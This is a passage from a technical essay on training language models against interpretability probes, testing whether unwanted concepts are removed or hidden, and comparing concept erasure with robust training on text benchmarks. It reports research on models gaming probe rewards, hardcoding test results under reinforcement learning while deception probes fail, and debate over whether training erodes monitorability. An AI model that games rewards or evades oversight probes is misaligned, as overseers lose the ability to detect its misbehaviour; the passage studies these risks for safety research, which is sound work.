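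When the model runs without the probes, the trained weights account for only a 10% reduction. To reach the 58% reduction, the system must also generate 32 responses to each doubtful claim and use the reward probes to select one. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so roughly half of the headline reduction is possible without reinforcement learning.

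In the finished system, the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and about 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the hallucinations the probes caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

The trained model doesn't seem to have improved by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time.

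Scores on ten standard benchmarks also changed little. MMLU fell the most, from 69.2% to 67.2%, and the others moved by no more than 1 point. But Prasad and colleagues measured the original model at 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8%, and at 72.3% on another where Google reports 94.4%. Their test set-up evidently missed much of what the model can do, so it could also have missed some damage.

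The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini and web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes. When they chose among 256 responses from the original model, selecting by probe score also resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than selecting by Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10.

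These results are close to in-distribution because the test questions resemble those used in training. Gemini, with the same prompts and search tools, produced both the probes' labels and the final evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but an error that Gemini makes consistently could raise both the reward and the measured result. They did not test whether the probes still recognise false claims on unfamiliar subjects or in a different kind of text, which matters because the harmfulness probes described earlier lost most of their accuracy when the dataset changed.

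### A score as a reward, or a gradient through the probe

A probe can guide training in two different ways, one of which is to add its reading to the loss as a concept penalty. Suppose a linear probe computes the reading s = w·z from an activation z = Mx, where *w* has length one and *M* is a matrix of weights that the model is learning. The gradient of this penalty with respect to *M* is wxᵀ, so one step of size η lowers the reading by η‖x‖². The gradient gives the exact direction for moving the model's activations away from what the probe detects, but the text the model writes may not change at all.

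Using the score as a reward gives the model much less information. Suppose Gemma writes two corrections of the same claim, and the probe gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so training makes the first correction more likely, with a weight of 0.2, and the second less likely, with a weight of −0.2. In general the update is proportional to

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward and *b* is a baseline such as the average. The probe contributes a number, and no gradient passes through it to the activations.

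Even so, if the probe read the model being trained, its score for an unchanged text could drift as the weights changed. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by feeding the text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and running the reward probes on that copy. The score then depends only on the text, so the model can raise it only by writing something different. Bhalla and colleagues' reward shaping for safeguards is more restricted still, because they computed all the refusal scores once, before DPO, on answers already in the dataset, so nothing the model learned could change them.

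Steering acts on the activations of the model being trained, and the refusal experiments suggest that the model adapted to it. After steering on chosen answers, the refusal direction had less effect on the model's behaviour, even when Bhalla and colleagues re-estimated it from the trained model. The direction kept most of its effect after reward shaping or example filtering.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether their reward probes still worked after training. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, first with activations from the original Gemma and then with activations from the trained one. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same, although this was a single run. It is harder to tell whether the probes for detecting false claims still worked. Before training, they separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.94, but the later figures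 are for precision and recall, which measure something different, and they also include mistakes in marking where a claim begins and ends.

A model can still game the reward when the probe is frozen. If the probe gives high scores to a confident tone or a particular phrase, reinforcement learning can train the model to use it. Prasad and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because separate checks by Gemini found more successful corrections as training went on. They conclude that learning to correct claims was easier for the model than fooling the probe. They trained for only 360 steps, however, and accept that further optimisation could change this.

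## Checking whether the unwanted concept is gone or only hidden

Suppose the review firm has fine-tuned its model against a probe for the cue word, and the probe's reading has fallen almost to zero. The model may have stopped using the cue, or it may still use the cue but encode it somewhere the probe doesn't measure (leakage). The probe may also have stopped working, because fine-tuning moved the activations and the probe's direction or cutoff no longer fits them. The reading would be almost zero in all three cases, so the developer needs tests that weren't used in training to distinguish them.

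### Editing the cue in the input

The most direct test doesn't require access to the activations. The developer deletes the cue word from reviews that contain it, inserts it into reviews that don't, and compares the model's answers before and after each edit. If the answers change, the model still uses the cue, even if a probe doesn't detect it.

Comparing probabilities as well as labels can reveal effects that labels alone would miss. Suppose a classifier's log-odds of "positive" rise by 2.2 for positive content and fall by 2.2 for negative content, and rise by 1 when the cue is present and fall by 1 when it is absent. Deleting the cue from a positive review then lowers the probability of "positive" from 96% to 77%, but the label stays the same.

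Nobody can edit a tweet to change its author's gender, and a tone is nearly as hard to change cleanly. For such concepts, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A/A\*|

A is the model's accuracy on the minority groups, where the concept and the label don't follow their usual pattern. A\* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same groups. Kumar and colleagues train the clean classifier on examples that all have the same value of the concept, so the concept can't help it predict the label. If the clean review classifier is 90% accurate, the cue-only model scores 1 and a model that is 72% accurate scores 0.2. On artificial sentences, where they could also edit the concept, the two measures had a correlation of 0.83.

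The score depends on having minority examples. A clean classifier trained only on reviews with the cue would have just 25 negative reviews to learn from.

### Training a fresh probe

A model can pass these tests and still represent the concept, which matters if somebody later fine-tunes the model again or uses its activations for another task. To check whether the concept is still represented, the developer trains a new linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. Comparing the new probe with the old one also shows whether the old probe still works.

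Sometimes a probe misclassifies examples after further training only because its cutoff is wrong. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) took a probe trained on a base model and applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning. The probe separates problems whose answer can be derived from those whose answer can't, and a positive score means "derivable". In ten runs, the average score for underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff would put a typical one in the wrong class. But derivable problems scored higher, at +22 to +27, and the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, was 0.92 to 0.99.

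A detector can also fail more thoroughly without anyone training against it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to hardcode the expected result of a programming test through ordinary reinforcement learning. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe trained on examples of hardcoding reached 1.00. The models also called hardcoding acceptable in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%, so they may no longer have represented it as dishonest. The developer should therefore train the fresh probe on examples of the exact behaviour it is meant to detect.

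Success with the old probe is informative only if the model has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) leaves out a preliminary test on reinforcement-learning checkpoints because their activations had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of the base models.

A successful fresh probe can also mislead, because it may predict the cue from other information correlated with it. The opinion expressed matches the label in 90% of the reviews, and the label matches the cue in 95%. A probe that uses only the opinion would guess the cue correctly in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of reviews, even if the model had discarded the cue word.

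He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, calculate how well the label alone predicts a concept. The AUROC is

½ + |β|/2

where β is the share of positive labels among examples with the concept, minus the share among those without it. For the cue, β = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the label alone gives 0.95. A probe with a higher AUROC is reading something beyond the label, but a lower AUROC doesn't rule this out. The better test is to calculate the AUROC separately for positive and negative reviews, where the label can't help. If it is reliably above 0.5 in either group, the activations still contain information about the cue that the label doesn't.

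### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, edits activations directly so that, provably, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that, for a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's average activation. If the averages are equal, the probe can therefore do no better than give every example the same prediction.

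Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

On BERT's representations of short biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender classifiers to random accuracy, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. So a linear classifier can still treat two groups differently even when no linear classifier can tell them apart overall.

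The guarantee is also limited to convex losses such as cross-entropy, so a linear rule can still beat a constant guess on accuracy. Suppose an activation *z* is 0 when the cue is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. The average of *z* is 0 in both cases, so a logistic regression trained on *z* ends up making a constant guess. Yet the rule "present if *z* is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time on balanced data, and a rule that uses *z*² is always right.

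This is why a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, comes after the linear one. If the probe finds the concept, the model's later layers could use it too, since they are also nonlinear. If the probe doesn't find the concept, a different network still might. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from finding the concept and leave the rest of the activation intact.

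#### Erased overall, readable within each label

He and colleagues prove a further limit. When the concept and the label are correlated, linear erasure can't hide the concept both overall and within each label without losing all linear information about the label.

The reviews show why. If opinions always match the labels, the difference in means is c + 0.9s, as before, with *c* the cue's shift and *s* the opinion's. Erasure has to reduce this to zero. The cue's remaining shift must then be −0.9 times the opinion's remaining shift. Measured in units of the latter, the four groups end up here:

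| Group | Reviews | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, cue present | 475 | 0.1 |
| Positive, cue absent | 25 | 1.0 |
| Negative, cue present | 25 | −0.9 |
| Negative, cue absent | 475 | 0.0 |

The average activation is 0.05 with or without the cue, so the erasure has worked as promised. But among positive reviews, the cue still lowers the activation from 1.0 to 0.1, which any probe could detect. Opinions are also hard to read from the activation now, because 95% of the reviews are at 0.1 or 0.0.

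He and colleagues found this pattern in image models. After they applied LEACE, concepts could still be detected among images with the same label in all four models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In chest X-rays, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe predicted the tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, which suggested successful removal.

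They also warn against testing a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. The probe's AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5 by construction, so the score provides no evidence about new data.

Their alternative equalises the averages within each label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, without making the tube much easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. On the reviews, this method would depend on the 25 exceptions in each class.

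### When the probe learns the wrong features

Many removal methods lack such a guarantee because they use a trained probe to decide what to remove. Kumar and colleagues argue that this can leave the concept in place, damage useful features, or both. The probe tends to rely partly on features the task needs, even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy.

A probe trained to detect the cue can also rely on the opinion, because common training losses favour a wide margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Let *p* measure the cue and *m* the opinion. Suppose reviews with the cue are at (p, m) = (1, 1) or (3, −1), and those without it are at (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). A probe that uses only *p* classifies all of them correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights *p* and *m* equally also classifies them all correctly, but with a margin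 of 1.41, so training favours it.

Projecting out this tilted direction turns (p, m) into ((p − m)/2, (m − p)/2). A classifier that used only the opinion *m* now receives (m − p)/2 instead, so it also depends on the cue *p*, which it ignored before. For the review at (1, 1), which had a clear opinion, this value is 0.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept to begin with, so a good removal method should have had no effect on them. They used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. Of the four tasks, one was to detect contradictions in MultiNLI, with negation words as the unwanted concept. Two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, and the fourth used artificial sentences.

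INLP eventually reduced the MultiNLI classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between concept and label except zero, where it left the classifier intact. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one run on the artificial sentences, by the time accuracy began to drop, editing the concept changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, whereas it had hardly affected the original classifier.

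They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the classifier and a probe together so that the probe fails to detect the unwanted concept. On MultiNLI, this lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other three datasets. It also made a MultiNLI classifier that had not been using negation start to use it. The scores come from the minority groups, so they measure performance under a shift in the mix of groups.

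The proofs assume a fixed representation, and the experiments cover only two families of methods, but Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways. Researchers can easily adopt their check, which is to apply a removal method to a clean model before using it on a suspect one and see whether the answers change.

### Ablating the concept after training

If a fresh probe finds the concept, the developer can ablate it in the finished model and see whether the answers change. The developer should also ablate a random direction of the same size for comparison. Checking attributions is a weaker substitute, since a model can have the right attributions and still compute its answer from something else.

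*LEACE* used this test to check whether language models rely on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information at every layer raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69, so the model does use something that the erasure removed. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, presumably because it also damaged other features. The size of the effect therefore depends on the erasure method as well as the model.

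In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, although linear probes detected it most accurately at earlier layers. A developer who ablates only where the probe is most accurate could miss the layer where the model uses the concept.

Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers lost accuracy under INLP even though they had never used the concept, so an ablation that changes nothing is easier to interpret than one that changes the answers. If ablating the cue direction changes the review model's answers but editing the cue word in the text doesn't, the direction probably also encodes some of the reviewer's opinion.

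### A different unwanted rule

The model may also have replaced the cue with another shortcut, such as review length. Testing on reviews from a website that reverses only the original cue would not reveal this. To find such a shortcut, the developer can group the test reviews by length and other plausible cues, repeat the search for concepts on the new model, and read some of its mistakes.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took two small models that comply with harmful requests and trained them against probes for harmfulness. Harmful compliance fell, but at most 1% of the selected models' responses were explicit refusals. The training discouraged harmful answers without specifying what a good answer looks like. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.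 Other answers only appeared to help, and many were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral 7B. A harmfulness score counts all of these as successes, so reading the outputs was essential.

### Training on the signal or saving it for audits

All these internal tests need a signal that still works after training. Training against a detector can weaken it, which is why some people argue against ever training on interpretability signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He argues that developers should train only on a model's output, because they rely on the methods that examine how it produced the output to find out when it misbehaves. Interpretability would then serve as a held-out test set.

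The argument resurfaced in February 2026, when Goodfire proposed predicting what a model would learn from each piece of data and then intervening to change what it learns. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on CAFT, replied that month that researchers should study such methods. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and that whether internal proxies are worse than behavioural ones is an empirical question. He also doubts that interpretability is much use as a test set yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

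He mainly argues that an intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well on the task only by defeating it. If an acceptable rule also does well, the intervention only has to make that rule easier for gradient descent to learn than a way around the intervention. In the penalised review classifier, for instance, a penalty weight of just over 0.05 was enough to make the classifier rely more on content than on the cue. CAFT offers partial support under an artificial shift, but it needs the wanted and unwanted concepts to be separable.

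Nanda worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe, say every 100 steps, than about those that use a frozen one. He expects that a developer who trains a model against a frozen probe could probably train a new probe that works afterwards. Repeatedly retraining the probe might produce a model whose concepts no probe can easily read, though he concedes that retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

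*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* has since tested both predictions. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With probes updated after every training step, compliance fell substantially. Updated probes also raised the honesty of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type. The prompts came from benchmarks outside the training data, so these results involve some distribution shift.

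Nanda was therefore right about effectiveness, but the feared loss of readability did not appear. Fresh linear probes for harmfulness had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the trained models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the originals. Probes for dishonesty had 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had already found that probes retrained after optimisation recovered high accuracy, and that training against an ensemble of probes added little.

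These results answer the strongest version of the critics' claim, at least for small models and moderate amounts of training. But the main figures for fresh probes come from held-out examples similar to those used to fit the probes, and most of that text was not written by the trained model. The figures show that the model can still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. An auditor needs to catch the model's own remaining bad answers, which could be harder. Nobody has established that the results extend to the largest models or to deliberate deception.

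An auditor wants harmfulness to stay readable in the activations, but a developer who set out to erase a cue word or a formatting habit would count the same AUROC as leakage. If the developer only wants the model to stop using the concept, it can stay readable, and the test is how the model behaves on the edited inputs.

#### Rewards and separate beliefs

The risk may also depend on how the probe is used in training. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, defends using a probe's score in the reward but not in the loss. Suppose the model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe detects cheating in 16 of them. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so rewarding them mostly reinforces honesty. This argument assumes that the probe stays accurate as the model changes. In Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiment, the reward probes still worked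 after training, which supports that assumption in one setting.

Updating the probe seems to matter less when it only supplies a reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found periodic retraining made little difference to honesty in that setting. Retraining made a large difference in the harmfulness experiments, where gradients passed through the probe. With strong enough penalties for cheating and for moving away from the original model, their honest models also passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

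Steven Byrnes offers a more limited defence in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with the critics that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but he thinks human brains do something similar safely enough to be worth studying. People feel compassion for a distant friend they believe is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. On his account, that reward updates desires, while prediction separately updates beliefs. The reward therefore puts no direct pressure on the beliefs it depends on, though Byrnes later added that indirect pressure remains.

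Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires, and no one has tested the proposal on a language model. Prasad and colleagues come closest by using a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training can't alter.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes a rule that developers can apply now, which is to train on any measure they like but keep others, uncorrelated with it, for validation. Probes trained on different data or read from different layers could serve as these other measures, although they may share blind spots or deteriorate together. The review firm can more easily set aside a collection of edited reviews that it never uses for training or for choosing the penalty weight. Developers who want to detect deception rarely have such a collection, so training on their only good probe is riskier for them.

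## Comparing gains and costs with robust training and data augmentation

The firm could also simply train on edited reviews like the ones it set aside for testing. If it can write a few dozen reviews in which the cue word appears with a label it doesn't usually go with, it can write a few hundred more for training, without reading any activations. A method that trains on an internal signal has to do better than this kind of data augmentation, or work in cases where augmentation can't.

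### Reweighting the examples

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to BERT in 2019, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

min_f max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(f)

L_g is the average loss of the model *f* on group *g*, and the weights q_g add up to one. Training gradually raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss, which in the reviews are the two groups of 25. Any reliance on the cue increases the loss in at least one of the four groups, so the best logistic classifier gives the cue no weight. But a large network can also lower the loss by memorising the 50 exceptions, so Group DRO usually needs strong regularisation or early stopping.

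Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues (2021), infers the weak groups from a model's mistakes. The developer trains a first model briefly, then trains a second time with more weight on the training examples the first model got wrong. If the first review model follows only the cue, it gets the 50 exceptions wrong. Counting each exception 19 times raises each group of 25 to 475, so the cue no longer predicts the label.

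JTT fails badly if the first model already relies on the content of the reviews. That model's mistakes are then the 100 sarcastic or muddled reviews, and counting each of them 19 times would make the content misleading in 68% of the weighted examples. The developer therefore needs a small validation set with group labels to choose the weight and the length of the first training run.

Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, freezes everything except the final classification layer, and refits that layer on data with the same number of examples from each group. For the reviews, 25 from each group would give a balanced set of 100. This takes little compute and uses no concept directions, but it works only if the frozen layers already represent the content in a form that a linear classifier can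 use.

Product-of-experts training (PoE) needs a small extra model that predicts the label from the cue alone. On the reviews, this model learns odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the label the cue indicates. Training multiplies these odds by the main model's odds and fits the product to the labels. When the cue and the content both indicate a positive review, the correct odds are 19 × 9 to 1. The small model supplies the factor of 19, so the main model learns only the factor of 9 from the content. The developer discards the small model after training.

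### Changing the data

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited examples, such as reviews with the cue inserted or deleted and the label unchanged. Adding 28 such reviews to each class reduces the odds in favour of the cue to 475 to 53, just below the content's 9 to 1, so 56 edits are enough to make the content a better predictor than the cue. Making the cue completely uninformative takes 900 edits.

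The other kind changes the opinion and the label but leaves the rest of the review alone. If an annotator turns "parcel arrived perfect" into "parcel arrived broken", the data gain a negative review with the cue, even if the annotator hasn't noticed that "parcel" is a cue. Doing this once to each of the 1,000 reviews would balance all four groups exactly. It would also remove the correlation between the label and any other cue the annotators left unchanged. I think this is the best argument for augmentation over methods that need a named concept. But annotators may keep making the same few changes, such as "perfect" to "broken", and the model may learn those words instead of how to read opinions.

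Language models can now write many of these edits. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several biases at once, including gender bias and a bias towards simple features, and reports better out-of-distribution robustness.

Input removal is a cruder method, in which a script deletes the cue from every text before training. It works for line breaks and placeholders, but not for words the model needs to understand the sentence. Data filtering, as in the Dolci experiments, removes the affected examples or tokens.

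In 2025, Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts request the unwanted trait. According to Bhalla et al., the request should raise the trait's probability by as much as training would have. Suppose 60% of the training answers flatter the user, and the model flatters 20% of the time without the request and 60% with it. With the request, the model already matches the data, so training should not change its rate of flattery. When the developer removes the request, the rate should return to about 20%.

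If the request raised the rate only to 40%, training would have to teach the model the rest. Assuming the effects add in log-odds, the finished model would flatter 36% of the time. If the request raised the rate too far, to 80%, training would reduce the model's tendency to flatter, and the finished model would flatter only 9% of the time. Preventative steering has the same property, but a prompt, unlike a fixed vector, can also include a conditional rule, such as "reviews that mention a parcel are positive". Prompting requires a model that follows instructions, which rules out BERT.

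The methods differ most in what the developer has to supply, and in what happens if the cue is right in every training review:

| Method | What the developer must supply | If the cue is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Two groups are empty, so it can't help |
| JTT | A small validation set with group labels | The first model makes no useful mistakes |
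| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced dataset | Works if the balanced data come from elsewhere |
| Product of experts | A model that uses only the cue | The small model explains every label, so the main model learns little |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Edited examples with correct labels | Works |
| Input removal | An exact list of what to delete | Works |
| Filtering out reviews with the cue | A detector for the cue | Leaves only negative reviews |
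| Inoculation prompting | A description of the cue | The prompt explains every label, so the model learns little |

### The record on CivilComments and MultiNLI

The task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Comments that mention certain demographic groups are toxic more often than average in the training data, so models learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. In MultiNLI, the cue is again negation. On both datasets, worst-group accuracy measures robustness only to a shift in the mix of groups.

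Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare several methods on BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4 | 63.7 | 80.9 | 66.8 |
| Group DRO | 81.8 | 70.6 | 81.1 | 76.0 |
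| Resampling | 82.2 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| LISA | 82.7 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| PDE | 86.3 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 65.8 |
| SCER | 81.7 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 76.8 |

Resampling draws examples so that the data are more balanced. LISA augments the data by interpolating between examples from different groups. PDE starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data. SCER, Park and colleagues' own method, uses an internal signal.

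A new method has to beat some very simple ones. Group DRO, an old method, raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points on CivilComments and 9 on MultiNLI. Resampling did even better on CivilComments, scoring only 0.7 points below SCER, and the standard deviations of those two results are 0.5 and 1.0.

More recently, researchers have tried to do without group labels. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, train a classifier to select causal features. They report that their method outperforms others that don't use group labels and is sometimes competitive with those that do.

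### Internal signals on the same tests

SCER combines Group DRO's focus on the worst group with a penalty on the classifier's use of a spurious direction, much like the penalty that Wu and colleagues applied to SAE latents. It gets its directions from group labels. For each group, Park and colleagues average the embeddings, which are the vectors that the final classification layer receives. The spurious direction Δ_s is the average difference between groups with the same label and different cues, and the core direction Δ_c is the average difference between groups with the same cue and different labels. For classifier weights β, the loss is then

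L = L_worst + λ_s (β·Δ_s)/‖β‖ − λ_c (β·Δ_c)/‖β‖

averaged over the classes. The length ‖β‖ takes account of how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Training lowers the loss by relying less on Δ_s and more on Δ_c. In the review example, Δ_s is the within-label comparison described earlier, so it would be close to the pure cue shift *c*.

On the text datasets, SCER's lead over the next best method was under 1 point. The internal signal helped more when exceptions were scarce, at least on ColorMNIST, a toy image task in which a digit's colour usually predicts its label. When the correlation between colour and label was 95%, adding the penalty terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. At 99%, SCER reached 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for Group DRO.

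Park and colleagues then removed one minority group from the training data. SCER reached 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO and 16.3% for resampling. SCER probably did better because the other label still has both colours, so the developer can estimate the spurious direction there and apply it to the label with the missing group. If colour predicted the label perfectly, both minority groups would be missing and this wouldn't work.

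*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. The method first searches for spurious patterns automatically. A language model reads unlabelled training examples in batches and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. If a pattern predicts a label in two separate parts of the data, GPT-4o edits it out of some texts while trying to preserve their meaning. If the classifier's probability for that label then falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

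In MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including negation and word overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, relied on six. In CivilComments, the search recovered six of the eight annotated demographic groups without using the annotations. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns from two film-review datasets. These patterns predicted the labels well, but the classifier relied on none of them by the paper's criterion.

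They then used the discovered patterns to define groups for robust training and directions for concept erasure. These are the worst-group accuracies on CivilComments in percent, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| SCER | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| Product of experts | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| LEACE | 65.4 | 64.6 |

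Last-layer retraining clearly performed best, and it roughly matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups. SCER and LEACE, the two methods that act on a concept's direction, gained 6 to 12 points but still scored well below last-layer retraining.

The methods ranked differently on HANS, which tests whether models judge sentence pairs by word overlap. A weighted version of PoE raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% while lowering its MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Last-layer retraining didn't meaningfully improve accuracy on HANS, presumably because the frozen layers didn't hold the right information in a usable form. LEACE lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points, so erasing the directions for word overlap and negation evidently removed much of what BERT needed for the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP to avoid this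 problem.

Ravuru and Srivastava's test is stronger evidence about LEACE than about CAFT, because LEACE erases linear information from a representation, while CAFT shapes what fine-tuning learns. Nobody seems to have tested CAFT, or a penalty on SAE latents, against Group DRO or counterfactual examples on the same shifted text data. For emergent misalignment, Casademunt and colleagues expect that training on examples of good behaviour would probably work better than CAFT. They designed CAFT for cases where nobody can supply such examples, such as when a model behaves well only while under evaluation.

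#### Deleting artefacts from the text

Mu and Chen compared CAST with input removal, which deletes the artefacts from the text, on hospital notes like those in the training data. At layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, input removal raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.855, almost the same as the 0.858 that CAST reached with a TopK SAE. In the other three combinations of model and layer, it lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.019. With a tuned threshold, however, input removal gave a higher F1 than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four combinations, and a higher F1 than CAST with a TopK SAE in two.

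A script gave all of the benefit in one setting and little or none in others, and each result comes from a single seed. Deleting line breaks and list markers from a note may also make section boundaries harder to see. CAST works on later activations, after the model has read the layout.

The only broad comparison of methods for text-generating models was done on Dolci, where data filtering often worked nearly as well as reward shaping and sometimes had fewer side effects.

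### What a fair comparison requires

Most of these comparisons favour one side in some way, and it's usually possible to tell how.

Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Some of the baseline figures in Park and colleagues' comparison come from earlier papers. PDE's average accuracy on MultiNLI is nearly 12 points below that of ordinary training, which looks more like the result of poorly chosen settings than a property of the method. A fair test gives every method, including ordinary fine-tuning, the same number of trial runs. The settings to tune include weight decay and early stopping, since Ghitu and colleagues found that weight decay explained much of the apparent benefit of gradient penalties.

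The methods should also receive the same outside information. Ravuru and Srivastava mostly do this by giving each method the same discovered patterns, but SCER received only the negation cue on MultiNLI. Its weaker result on HANS (59.6%) is therefore no surprise, since HANS tests word overlap. Outside information counts even when it isn't a group label. For example, a researcher who reads 200 latents and picks out the ones about gender has supplied knowledge that Group DRO could also have used.

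Researchers should not choose settings on the shifted test set. Wu and colleagues seem to have picked their penalty weight this way, and *UNMASK* contains a smaller case. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine patterns for BERT and all ten for RoBERTa. With ten, BERT's score under last-layer retraining would have been 70.7% instead of 71.8%. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it is larger than SCER's lead over its rivals in Park and colleagues' table.

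Comparisons need several seeds because worst-group accuracy depends on few examples, so a single run can mislead. The best HANS result had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced their patterns with the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels, last-layer retraining had a standard deviation of 6.9 points on CivilComments.

Robust training and augmentation need random controls, just as methods that use internal signals do, but researchers run them less often. A control for augmentation would add the same number of reviews, paraphrased without changing the cue or the opinion. A control for last-layer retraining would use a set of the same size, balanced only by label.

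Finally, a comparison should report results for every group, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. PoE reached 69.3% on CivilComments with the single-word patterns and 66.0% with the patterns from the full search. With the full-search patterns, it was more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight demographic groups but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Ravuru and Srivastava think the full search suppressed the link between group and toxicity more strongly, so the model missed more abuse. A comment that attacks a group has to mention it in some way, so the mention is partly legitimate evidence of toxicity.

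### Counting the costs

Most of the up-front compute in an SAE-based method goes to training the SAE. Mu and Chen trained each of theirs on about 410 million tokens from 200,000 notes. If each of the firm's 1,000 reviews has 100 tokens, one pass over the fine-tuning data processes 100,000 tokens, so training such an SAE would process as much text as 4,100 passes. The firm could skip this training if somebody had already published a suitable SAE for its model.

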